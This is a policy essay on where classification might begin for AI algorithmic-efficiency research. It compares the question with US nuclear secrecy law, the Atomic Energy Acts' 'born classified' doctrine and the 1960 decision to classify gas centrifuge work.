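# Where classification should begin in dual-use AI research

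## The chain from open research to a controlled technology

Dual-use research has civilian uses but can also help someone build weapons or do large-scale harm. Governments have long restricted parts of it, most thoroughly in nuclear physics. Their strongest tool is classification, a legal decision that only people the government has cleared may receive certain information. Some people who work on AI policy now ask whether parts of AI research need the same treatment. One candidate is work on algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the computing power (compute) needed to reach a given level of AI performance. Governments would then leave earlier and more general AI research open and begin classifying at the efficiency work.

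Any line of this kind has to fall somewhere between a scientific idea and a working technology. The path has roughly five stages, and uranium and AI both fit them:

1. A basic result. Physicists find that atoms of one element can differ in mass. Computer scientists find that a network of simple units can learn from examples.
2. A small-scale method. A laboratory device sorts a tiny sample of atoms by mass. A new training technique beats the old one on a small model.
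3. A method shown to work at scale. Test machines run reliably and cheaply enough that a full plant looks worth building. The training technique still pays off in a run that costs millions of dollars.
4. Engineering know-how. A team learns which materials, settings and repairs keep thousands of machines, or a months-long training run, going.
5. A finished system. This is the plant itself, or the trained model.

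Uranium enrichment is the nuclear example. Natural uranium is almost all the isotope uranium-238, and less than one per cent is the lighter uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with a few per cent of uranium-235, and a bomb needs a far higher share. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by their small difference in mass. In most methods each pass through a machine separates them only slightly, so the plant repeats the step many times. Operators who can make reactor fuel can keep repeating it until they have bomb material, so governments treat a fuel plant as a potential weapons plant.

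Scientists routinely publish basic results and small-scale methods, since publication earns them credit and lets others check the work. But the security value of a result usually becomes clear only later. Suppose 1,000 papers a year report cheaper ways to train small models, and ten of those methods turn out to matter for the largest ones. A government that classified all the papers at the small-scale stage would restrict 990 with no security value, and it would have to clear or turn away everyone who wanted to build on them. It could instead wait until work at scale showed which ten matter, but by then anyone interested would have read them.

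Controls are also hard to impose after information has been released. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the presidential order on classified information in the United States, lets an agency reclassify information it has declassified and released only if the agency head approves each document in writing and officials can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. A method that thousands of researchers have already downloaded would fail the second condition.

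### Algorithmic efficiency and its pace

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory uses 1,000 chips for 100 days to train a model that scores 70% on a science exam. A year later, a better training method reaches the same score with 250 of the same chips in 100 days. The compute required has fallen from 100,000 chip-days to 25,000, a fourfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency. If the price of calculation has also halved, training costs one-eighth as much, with a factor of four from the better method and a factor of two from cheaper calculation.

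In 2020 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published an early measurement of how much less compute newer programs needed in training to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Progress looked faster in translation and games, though OpenAI warned that it had only a few data points on a few tasks.

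Recent estimates show a much steeper decline, but they measure the dollar cost of running a finished model, whereas OpenAI measured the compute used in training. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

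Prices depend on more than algorithms. Chips improve, and companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Roodman and Bye offer this premium as one explanation for their finding that prices fall fastest at first. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of profit margins, they then looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should push the price towards the cost of the chips. On the science benchmark, the price of open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing out the improvement in hardware left a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

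Even that remainder is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues include in it both better training data and distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, which lowers the price much more than it lowers total compute. The 13-fold and 3-fold figures come from different periods and methods, so nobody can simply subtract one from the other. But a government that took 13-fold as the pace at which protectable secrets appear would overestimate that pace several times over.

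Evidence from training is close to the lower number. Tadepalli cites an analysis of 231 language models in which the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. In separate work that Tadepalli also uses, Hans Gundlach and other co-authors retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then projected the differences up to the compute of the largest training runs. They accounted for a total gain of 6,930-fold over those years, with 2,700-fold from changes whose benefit depends on scale and about 2.6-fold from everything else. These figures depend mostly on the projection, which is an extrapolation. If it is right, a test on a small model would reveal only a little of what the important methods were worth, and an official reading papers at the small-scale stage would have a poor chance of picking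 out the ten in 1,000.

### Classification, export control and trade secrecy

Three different legal arrangements can keep a method out of a rival's hands, and people often run them together.

Under the 2009 executive order, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can classify information for the first time. The government must own the information, have produced or commissioned it, or control it. The information must also fall into a listed category, one of which covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. If there is significant doubt, the official must leave the information unclassified. Classification binds the officials, contractors and grantees who handle the information. The order exempts basic scientific research "not clearly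 related to the national security" and forbids classifying information to restrain competition. An AI company that pays for its own research and holds no government secrets therefore falls outside the order. Nuclear information is the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes a whole category, Restricted Data, secret by definition.

Export controls require a licence before certain technologies can go to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department decides which commercial technologies need a licence, and the State Department decides which military ones do. The controls apply to companies and universities regardless of who funded the work. They also cover conversations inside the country, because the law treats sharing controlled information with a foreign national as a "deemed export". They largely exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research that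 its authors intend to publish.

Under trade secrecy, the company decides what to keep secret and can publish whenever it likes. Trade secrecy binds employees and partners who have signed agreements, and the courts will act against people who steal the secret, but it gives no protection against a competitor who works out the same method independently. AI companies guard many of their algorithmic insights this way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses "algorithmic insights" to mean techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems.

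If a national laboratory found the invented method that cut 1,000 chips to 250, an official could classify it, and the laboratory's staff could not publish it. If a company found it with its own money, the official could not classify it under the order. The Commerce Department could require a licence before the company sent the method to a foreign firm, but the company could publish the whole method in a conference paper, and the control would then largely lapse. In practice, companies mostly decide whether private efficiency work stays secret.

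### Why a government might want control, and why researchers object

Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, explains that governments keep information secret because it gives the nation a significant advantage over its adversaries, or would give those adversaries a damaging advantage if they obtained it. The United States government already sees AI in these terms. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that a June 2026 directive told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. Even if these finished systems are guarded, a rival that learned the methods behind them could build its own.

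Publishing more efficient AI training methods can weaken controls that rely on chips. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, and proposals for international agreements on AI often rely on counting chips, because chips are physical and hard to hide. Efficiency gains weaken both measures by reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts these gains at about 1.3-fold a year from hardware and about 3-fold from algorithms. It concludes that monitoring must cover a growing amount of compute, or start out broad, to catch training runs of a given capability. At that rate, a country limited to a tenth of the chips needed for some capability would reach it in a little over two years through algorithmic progress alone. This assumes the country learns the new methods as they appear. If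 the methods stayed secret instead of being published, it would have to find them itself.

The embargoing country also advances during those two years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which developers with less compute can reach a given capability, from a performance effect, in which every developer gets more out of the compute they have. In its model, the largest investor reaches a new capability first, and by the time a smaller one reaches it, the leader has moved further ahead. So efficiency research can leave a lead over rivals intact and still be dangerous, if a small group could misuse the capability.

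The danger of open research depends partly on defence, since defenders read the published papers too. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) makes this point about methods that need less training data. In that analysis, wider access need not increase misuse, because the net effect depends on how much defensive measures improve at the same time.

Tadepalli models the conditions under which AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate on its own, with no more chips or human researchers. Each doubling of research effort would have to more than double the AI research labour that a given stock of chips can supply. The central estimate is 1.07 doublings, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In 80% of simulations, efficiency was a tighter constraint than the range of research tasks AI can do. If that is right, efficiency research is the bottleneck for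 acceleration, which makes it an obvious target for control. Tadepalli's own priority is better measurement of efficiency progress, which secrecy would make harder for anyone outside the companies.

Researchers have objected to this sort of control since long before AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* describes the dispute over whether published science helps terrorists. Some scientists held that classifying selected results was enough and that new restrictions would only slow science down. Others preferred that scientists regulate themselves, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference when they agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Quist accepts the need for secrecy but counts its conflict with open democratic debate among its disadvantages.

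Efficiency work strengthens these objections because it lets a university with a few dozen chips do useful AI research at all. OpenAI noted in 2020 that notable results using little compute often come from academic institutions. A rule aimed at the largest laboratories could place the greatest burden on people who will never train a frontier model.

It is also unclear whether anyone could separate efficiency work from other AI research. OpenAI observed that when a capability first appears, algorithmic breakthroughs may already have brought its cost down from impossible to merely high, so one advance can be both a new capability and an efficiency gain. The Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, matched an earlier system's English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. Most large language models now descend from it, but an official reviewing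 the paper in 2017 would have seen an improvement in machine translation.

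## How the Atomic Energy Acts made a whole subject secret

### Physicists withhold their own papers, 1939–40

Specialists saw the military value of nuclear fission, a basic research result, within weeks of its discovery. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in Berlin that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. By March 1939 physicists elsewhere had measured the large amount of energy that fission releases. They also had evidence that each split frees two or three more neutrons, which could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and that uranium-235 was probably the isotope responsible. Many of them realised that uranium enriched in that isotope might make a bomb.

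In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their results on nuclear fission. Researchers would still send their papers to journals, to establish the date of a discovery, but would ask the editors to delay publication. Most of the American and British researchers were receptive, and the editors of the major journals agreed. According to Quist, the plan failed that year because Szilard's group had trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work, and because some American scientists saw no need to withhold anything. A voluntary hold works only if nearly everyone who can do the experiment takes part, since a single published paper reveals the result to everyone.

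The government's Advisory Committee on Uranium, formed in October 1939, had no interest in controlling information. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit. Some already had, including Szilard, who held back a paper in February. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a standing procedure through the National Research Council. His committee reviewed fission papers before publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers. Withheld papers could appear later under their original dates. No law required any of this, and the United States was not yet at war.

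Quist thinks the most important withheld paper was probably one on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Many reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the paper's measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well. The American reactor programme used graphite. German scientists made similar measurements, got a wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it for key experiments. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. That is plausible, but it assumes that they would have trusted a foreign figure over their own, and that using graphite would have brought them much closer to a weapon before the war ended.

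The censorship was also incomplete. The Princeton physicist L. A. Turner held back a paper on making plutonium, another possible bomb material, in a reactor. Shortly afterwards the journal *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper on the new element neptunium that contained a clue to the same idea, and Britain protested through its embassy. The lack of papers was itself a clue to a Soviet nuclear physicist, who noticed how few American papers on the nucleus appeared in 1940 and 1941 and concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

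Secrecy slowed the Americans down too. Quist thinks they probably lost significant time because Breit was secretive about one line of bomb research, and because the chairman of the uranium committee failed to pass on a 1941 British report on whether a bomb was feasible. Szilard came to regret the rules that confined each scientist to a narrow task. In December 1945 he told the Senate that these rules had kept the Americans from realising that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. By his account, the Americans should have known this in the autumn of 1940, but they learned it in mid-1941 from British scientists who worked without such rules.

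### The line Congress tried to draw

After the war Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. A bill drafted in the War Department failed after scientists who had worked on the bomb attacked its provisions for military control and strict security. On 20 December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that would let scientists freely share "basic scientific information" while the government restricted "related technical information".

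The draft classed theoretical knowledge and "all results capable of accomplishment" as basic, and the "processes or techniques" for achieving those results as technical. A physicist could therefore have announced that a machine had enriched uranium but not explained how the machine worked. Scientific papers normally do both. At a hearing in January 1946, W. H. Davis told the senators that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion".

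A further weakness is that the McMahon draft would have left results open, including the wartime carbon measurement, which in Quist's account mattered more than any other withheld paper. A competent rival can learn from a single number which approach to pursue. Similarly, an AI company that announces a training run with a quarter of the usual chips tells its competitors that the saving is possible, even if it keeps the method secret.

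The senators had other reasons for caution. News of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada broke in early 1946, and Congress doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 would protect atomic information well enough. Scientists also repeatedly told the committee that nobody could separate the peaceful uses of atomic energy from the military ones. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb during the war, testified that its hardest task had been obtaining the uranium or plutonium. On that view, a country that learned to produce these materials for power stations would have done much of the work towards a weapon.

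Congress dropped McMahon's distinction in the Atomic Energy Act of 1 August 1946, which placed almost the whole subject in a new category, Restricted Data. The 1954 Act that replaced it defined the category similarly. In both Acts, Restricted Data meant "all data concerning" three subjects, except data that officials had released.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization" | "design, manufacture, or utilization" |
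| Materials | production of "fissionable material" | production of "special nuclear material" |
| Energy | use of that material to produce "power" | use of that material to produce "energy" |
| Test for release | publication possible without "adversely affecting" the common defence and security | publication possible without "undue risk" to the common defence and security |

"Special nuclear material" includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Congress chose the wider term in 1954 because it also wanted to cover fuel for fusion reactors. Neither definition has an exception for basic science or privately funded work.

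### Born classified, step by step

Because of this definition, lawyers and officials describe Restricted Data as "born classified". Suppose a chemist at a private company works out a better way to enrich uranium. On the government's reading of the Act, the law applies as follows:

1. The chemist's notes are data on the production of special nuclear material, so they meet the definition. It makes no difference that the company has no government contract and that the chemist has never seen a secret document.
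2. They become Restricted Data as soon as they exist. No official has to read them or even know about them.
3. The Act does not forbid the chemist to have the idea, but it prohibits passing the idea to anyone without authority to receive it. A chemist with no security clearance could even lose the right to keep the notes.
4. The information stays secret until officials declassify it.

Information under the executive order, by contrast, can spread until an official decides to classify it.

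Quist adds that the Act never calls Restricted Data "classified", but readers infer it because the Act provides for declassification. Although the secrecy is automatic in law, officials have to decide whether a given document meets the definition, so in practice they set its limits. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme, first made these decisions, and the Department of Energy makes them now.

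For years the doctrine rarely affected outsiders. The government controlled nearly every part of atomic energy after the war, so most new information came from people in its own facilities who already had clearances. Quist contrasts this with conventional military technology, much of which came from private companies that hoped to sell it to the government. AI research is much closer to conventional military technology in this respect, since companies do most of the work on the largest models.

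### How officials opened the subject up again

A law that made a whole subject secret needed a way to release most of it. Under the 1946 test, officials could publish data only if this would not adversely affect the country's security. A hypothetical report on cooling a power reactor might help a hostile state a little, so an official applying that test strictly would have to refuse to publish it. Under the 1954 test, the official can decide that the risk is small and worth taking.

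Congress loosened the test because American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and because President Eisenhower had offered in December 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The new Act gave industrial progress and public understanding as reasons to spread information. It also required the Commission to keep reviewing Restricted Data and its classification guides for more information it could release. From 1955 companies could apply for permits to see Restricted Data with civilian uses.

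A classification guide is a list of topics with an instruction for each, such as whether it is secret and at what level. Trained staff look up the topic and mark the document accordingly. Officials used these guides to draw, one subject at a time, the line that Congress had failed to draw in a general formula. The Commission's 1960 guide, for example, covered gas centrifuges. Outsiders may be unable to see where the line is, however. By 1997 seven headquarters guides covered the separation of uranium and plutonium isotopes, and most of them were themselves secret.

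Officials also found it hard to correct a release that had gone too far. During the 1950s the Commission declassified almost everything about extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Quist writes that some releases between 1955 and 1978 later looked unwise because they helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the concern. But government lawyers read the 1954 Act as preventing officials from reclassifying Restricted Data once they had released it. In 1981 Congress partly remedied this by letting the Energy Department restrict some sensitive nuclear information without classifying it.

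### What the Energy Department released about isotope separation, and what it kept

The government does not apply the born classified doctrine to new ways of separating isotopes. Notices published in 1967 and 1972 let researchers work openly on any method other than gaseous diffusion or the gas centrifuge until it showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of bomb-usable material, at which point the information became classified.

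The Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group, a panel of technical experts, reviewed the Energy Department's secrets. Its *Report of the Nuclear Materials Production Working Group* (1997) explains that concepts and small-scale experiments stayed open until there was enough evidence that a production method was practical. A practical method could produce at least one critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, in about a year. The group gave three reasons. The policy encouraged laboratory research with major scientific benefits, saved government effort, and kept the department from lending credibility to people promoting unproven inventions, because a decision to classify an invention would suggest that it worked.

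This policy starts classification when a method looks ready to work at scale. The threshold is a physical quantity, which officials can estimate from data on the method's output. Algorithmic efficiency has no natural counterpart to a critical mass. A fourfold reduction in compute may be decisive for a country with a quarter of the chips it needs but irrelevant to one with a hundredth.

The group recommended keeping this policy and went through the established methods one by one:

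| Subject | Open, or a candidate for release | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| New and unproven methods | Concepts and small-scale experiments | Key details, once practical quantities look feasible |
| Gaseous diffusion | Theory; membranes for other industries, if made in a classified factory | The uranium barrier, how to make it, and key features of the compressor seals |
| Gas centrifuge | Theory; some facts about which sites and programmes were connected | Core design, manufacturing and operating technology |
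| Laser separation of uranium | Items that the US enrichment company had asked to have released | Certain features of the separator and limited data on the lasers |
| Isotopes that cannot fuel a bomb | Scientific basis and most applications | Methods that a user could easily switch to uranium or plutonium |
| Light isotopes such as deuterium | Nearly everything | Some details of the American lithium-6 process |

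Most of the secrets are engineering details. The theory and some early designs were widely available, yet only eight countries had sizeable enrichment capacity in 1997. The group wrote that each developer had to spend years rediscovering many of the details, and it took this as evidence that protecting core technology was worthwhile. It also judged that classification and export controls had been quite successful in restricting the flow of American technology. It is unclear from the record how much of that was due to secrecy, because enrichment plants are also expensive and hard to hide, and suppliers restricted equipment as well as information.

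The group's clearest warning came from electromagnetic separation, which American scientists used during the war and the government later declassified. Many years afterwards, Iraq made it a significant part of a secret weapons programme. The method was an expensive way to make reactor fuel, but cost mattered much less to a government that wanted material for a few bombs. The group concluded that officials should sometimes keep technology secret even when the United States considers it obsolete.

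### The 1998 regulation and its later changes

These practices had no published rulebook until the Energy Department issued Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations on December 31, 1997. It took effect in June 1998. Under the original text, *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information*, officials start by presuming that 14 areas are unclassified, including basic science, one major type of fusion research and civilian power reactors (but not enrichment technology). They presume that six others are classified, including detailed weapon designs and features specific to military reactors.

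For enrichment, a general description of a production process and its theory is presumed open, while the details of its critical steps or components are presumed secret. This is close to the line in McMahon's draft, but it works better as a presumption because an official can depart from it when the facts of a case require. McMahon's definition would have been fixed in a statute.

Officials then consider whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would make the system look absurd, whether it would significantly help an adversary produce weapons or nuclear material, and whether publishing it would benefit the public or the economy. To classify it, they must be able to identify and describe an undue risk. If there is "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy, they may not classify it.

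Quist doubts that the Act permits this last rule. Congress made the data secret by definition, so an official who declines to classify it because of doubt is in effect declassifying it. The regulation gives the power to declassify to a different official. It also lets the department classify new information in a subject it has already opened, unless the information has spread widely.

Private work gets special protection, since only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, personally and in writing. The department must then publish a notice that does not reveal the secret. The Secretary first used this power in 2001, for the SILEX laser enrichment process. The regulation describes classification as a decision, which fits poorly with the idea that the information was secret from the moment it was created. But it does not repeal the definition in the Act, so a private inventor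 whose work no official has reviewed is in an uncertain legal position. Requiring a personal signature is practical only when such cases are rare, and a cabinet secretary could face hundreds of candidates a year if a similar rule covered AI efficiency research.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) has since reorganised the whole rule, effective January 2019. It added the risk of helping terrorists to the questions officials must weigh. It also dropped an annual report on how the system was working, because the public had asked for it only once since 1997. The provision on private work changed only in wording. The department amended the rule again in June 2023, with corrections that November. The July 2026 version of *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* in the Code of Federal Regulations keeps the 20 presumptions, the significant doubt rule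 and the Secretary's signature. New information that meets the definition is still presumed secret until the director of the classification office makes a first decision.

In May 2026 the Department of Energy tried to make Part 1045 expire after five years unless the Secretary extended it. Its *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) was part of a wider effort to make old energy regulations lapse by default. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the measure on 9 July after critical comments, but that an identical proposal was still pending. If Part 1045 lapsed, the Act would still define nuclear information as secret, but the safeguards for private authors and the significant doubt rule would disappear.

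### Time to assess a discovery

The government's main argument for born classification is that it gives officials time to assess new information before it spreads. Its lawyers made this argument in 1979, when they sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), they told the court that Congress wanted to keep sensitive information from spreading before the United States had "the opportunity to assess its importance". In a 1980 letter accompanying a study of the doctrine by the historian Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department told the committee that born classification was as vital in an era of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the Second World War.

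The events of 1939 give this argument some support. Szilard wanted the same extra time but could not get it by persuasion. An American statute can bind every researcher in the country, including those who see no danger. But it could not have bound Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was one of the two reasons the voluntary plan failed.

In a *George Washington Law Review* article reprinted in the House committee's report, the legal scholar Mary Cheh argued that Congress never clearly gave the government this power over private citizens. Cheh conceded that the definition is broad enough to cover them, but argued that other parts of the Act suggest Congress had government information in mind. The 1954 Act also says that the Commission may not restrict information unless a law gives it that power. The Commission, fearing that it would lose implied powers, had asked Congress to leave that sentence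 out, but Congress kept it. Cheh concluded that the Energy Department could not impose clearance rules on private researchers and that, at most, the Act's criminal penalties for communicating Restricted Data might apply to them.

Cheh objected on constitutional grounds to the breadth of the law. The Act prohibits communicating nuclear information whether it is harmful, useful or harmless, although so much was already public that only a small part of the rest could do serious damage. Cheh argued that a restriction on speech has to be much narrower.

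The need for time to assess a discovery justifies a temporary hold, but the Act sets no time limit. The 1998 regulation did give the director 90 days to decide when someone with authorised access submitted information that might be Restricted Data. The department's treatment of isotope separation also weakens the claim that secrecy must begin as soon as information exists. Officials let new methods develop in the open for decades, and the 1997 group reported that officials had only rarely needed to classify research done outside the government.

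They could wait partly because turning a laboratory method for separating isotopes into a working plant takes years of costly engineering, which left time to assess the method. Using a published training method may require only some code and access to chips, which would leave far less time.

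## How gas centrifuge research was classified in 1960

For most of the 1950s, American officials let scientists publish much of their research on the gas centrifuge, on the understanding that secrecy would begin once the method looked able to produce uranium-235 in quantity. In 1960 they decided it had reached that point, and within a year West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to keep their improvements secret. Among the nuclear cases, this is the closest precedent for a rule that leaves a field open until a cheaper method arrives.

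A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form at high speed, so the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards and the lighter uranium-235 collects nearer the centre. A plant links many of these machines in a cascade.

### Foreign laboratories take up an abandoned method

*Dreams of Declassification* (Kleemans, 2023) dates the idea of separating isotopes by centrifuge to 1919, when two British physicists proposed it. The American physicist Jesse Beams first separated isotopes this way in 1934, using chlorine. The Manhattan Project tried the method on uranium, but according to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), General Groves stopped the work partly because the trial machines kept breaking down. The project turned to gaseous diffusion, which forces gas through membranes. Diffusion plants were enormous and used vast amounts of electricity, but they were reliable.

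Once the United States owned these plants, it had little reason to pay for a rival method. In November 1954 a committee appointed by the Atomic Energy Commission recommended a steady programme of centrifuge development, but the Commission never carried it out. According to the Commission's *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960), a secret staff paper, three studies in 1957 found that centrifuges could not compete with diffusion on a large scale. Beams continued his work at the University of Virginia on a modest budget.

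Germany and the Netherlands had no diffusion plants. Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on centrifuges for the German wartime nuclear project, continued this work at the University of Bonn in the 1950s. The Commission's staff reported that the Germans did not want to blindly copy a method the Americans had chosen under wartime pressure, and liked the idea of several small plants in different places. The federal government, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and private industry paid for the work. The researchers published many of their results, and a German instrument company sold the machines. Jacob Kistemaker, the physicist who led Dutch enrichment research, heard a talk on centrifuges in Hamburg in November 1954 and soon started a Dutch programme.

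### Brazil's order and Zippe's journey

American officials first moved against gas centrifuges in 1954, when the technology was still far from practical. Brazil's National Research Council had secretly sent three chemists to West Germany, then still under Allied occupation, to learn about centrifuges. The Brazilians also openly asked the occupation authorities to let the firm Sartorius build and ship three low-capacity machines. Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who led the effort, and Groth assured the US High Commissioner, James Conant, that the purpose was peaceful. The State Department concluded that the sale was "contrary to U.S. interests", and the responsible Allied board voted against it on 9 November. Burr has found no record of the department's reasons but guesses that it objected to almost any country acquiring even basic nuclear technology while no international rules existed.

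The refusal worked only because the Allies still controlled German exports. West Germany soon regained that control, and Brazil received its machines a few years later.

A much better design came out of the Soviet Union, which had put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on centrifuges after the war. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, led the experiments there on a small machine that was far simpler than anything in the West. The Soviet authorities released the group in 1956, and Zippe felt free to pass on what he knew. Kleemans describes how Zippe travelled from Vienna to Amsterdam in April 1957 to attend a symposium that had turned down his application. When it ended, he talked to Kistemaker for two hours, and within days the Dutch had abandoned their own design for one like his. Kistemaker went to Vienna in June to learn more, but by then Zippe had an agreement with the German company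 Degussa and could no longer talk, so the first effective restriction on his knowledge in the West was commercial.

In 1958 the Commission recruited Zippe to reproduce the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia, where it then had two centrifuge projects under opposite secrecy rules. Beams's group worked in a secure area on a more ambitious machine, with about $300,000 a year. Zippe worked in an open area for a total of $108,000, and the Commission distributed his progress reports. Officials would later worry most about the simplicity of Zippe's machine.

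### Cheaper output counts as a breakthrough

The Commission had set its threshold in advance. The American centrifuge programme was secret, but officials could declassify experimental work on the machine's mechanical design until it became apparent that the work could reasonably be used to produce large quantities of uranium-235. The staff called this point a "breakthrough". They had chosen a lenient rule partly because the Germans and Dutch had caught up with the Americans or passed them, and were publishing, so strict American secrecy would have withheld little that a reader could not find in a German journal.

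Charles Marshall, the Commission's director of classification, argued for tightening the rule in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* (1959). His memorandum, dated 7 December, warned against letting an "unfriendly nation" have the method. In about 14 years the Germans had raised each machine's output and cut costs, both more than tenfold. Marshall believed they could build a working plant without any further advance.

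Marshall was thinking mainly of China. He reasoned that a country short of electricity could not run a diffusion plant for many years, but might soon be able to buy a centrifuge plant on the open market. Although he knew more than any other official about what the United States was protecting, he was wrong about diffusion, as the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) points out. China had already begun to build a diffusion plant, which it completed in 1963.

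Two contractors then estimated the cost of centrifuge enrichment. General Electric concluded that after three years of development the United States could build a centrifuge plant for about $17 million and produce enriched uranium at roughly the Commission's price. Some 20 to 30 countries had most of the skills to do the same. A plant based on the already published German design would have produced uranium-235 at about ten times that price.

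Union Carbide, which ran the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge, estimated in February 1960 how long countries at three levels of industrial development would need to be able to make bomb material with centrifuges. It revised the figures in 1964, after several years of American experiments, and separated countries with technical knowledge of the American work from those without it. The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) sent a summary of the revised study to the White House.

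| Level of industry | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without American knowledge | 1964, with American knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Limited | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| Little | Egypt | 8 years, with help from an advanced country | Probably could not develop a machine | 9 years, with imported machines and foreign advisers |

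The National Security Archive gives nine years for the middle group without American knowledge, but the summary says 12. The 1964 figures exclude the time needed to develop the weapon, though a country might do that in parallel.

The gap between the last two columns is the closest thing in the record to a measure of what secrecy was worth. Union Carbide estimated that American know-how would save an advanced country three years and a moderately advanced one five. But when the company made its first estimate, it had seen no sign that anyone had successfully run even two centrifuges linked together. The summary's cost table also assumes that a country with American knowledge has blueprints. If the estimates of years rest on the same assumption, the gap measures the time saved by a country that stole the blueprints, and one that only read scientific papers would save less.

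Scientists had understood for 40 years how a centrifuge could separate isotopes, so none of these studies reported a new physical principle. The new machines produced more enriched uranium for the same money and electricity, which brought a plant within reach of more governments. On 9 April 1960 the Commission's staff wrote that the "breakthrough" had occurred and that both existing and future American work now warranted classification. Officials had already stopped declassifying new results.

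The United States wanted to keep the improvement secret, although it stood to gain much less from it than a country with no diffusion plants. The Commission's production division saw only a slim possibility that centrifuges would ever compete with the large American diffusion plants, and it expected no need for extra capacity for at least ten years.

General Electric's price comparison, which triggered classification, also came late if the concern was weapons. It showed when a centrifuge plant might be commercially viable, but a government that cared as little about cost as Iraq's later did could already have worked from the design published in journals.

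### The options and the objections

On 6 February 1960 the Commission briefed officials from the White House, the CIA and the Departments of State and Defense. George Kolstad, a senior member of its staff, presented three options: classify the work, expand American research, or develop centrifuges jointly with the British, Dutch and Germans. Other options emerged over the following months.

| Option | Who raised it | Main difficulty |
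|---|---|---|
| Classify American work and persuade the allies to do the same | Commission staff, with the support of Secretary of State Christian Herter | It depended on Bonn and The Hague |
| License exports of machines, whether or not research stayed open | Commission staff | Published designs would still circulate |
| Build one plant under international control, or develop centrifuges through Euratom, the European atomic energy community | Arthur Hartman, State Department | Through Euratom, the French might gain access |
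| Ask scientists to regulate themselves | Karl Carstens, German Foreign Ministry | A single laboratory could break ranks |
| Sell so much cheap American reactor fuel that nobody else would enter the business | John McCone, the Commission's chairman | It would not deter a government that wanted weapons |
| Declassify American work and exchange results openly with the Germans and Dutch | Commission staff, as a fallback if the allies refused | It would help the method spread |

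The staff wrote that if the Germans and Dutch would not agree to controls, there might be a "serious question" whether classifying American work served any real purpose. In that case the United States could at least exchange its results for German and Dutch ones. The staff wanted export controls whether or not the two countries agreed, because a country that had not learned to build a centrifuge could still import one.

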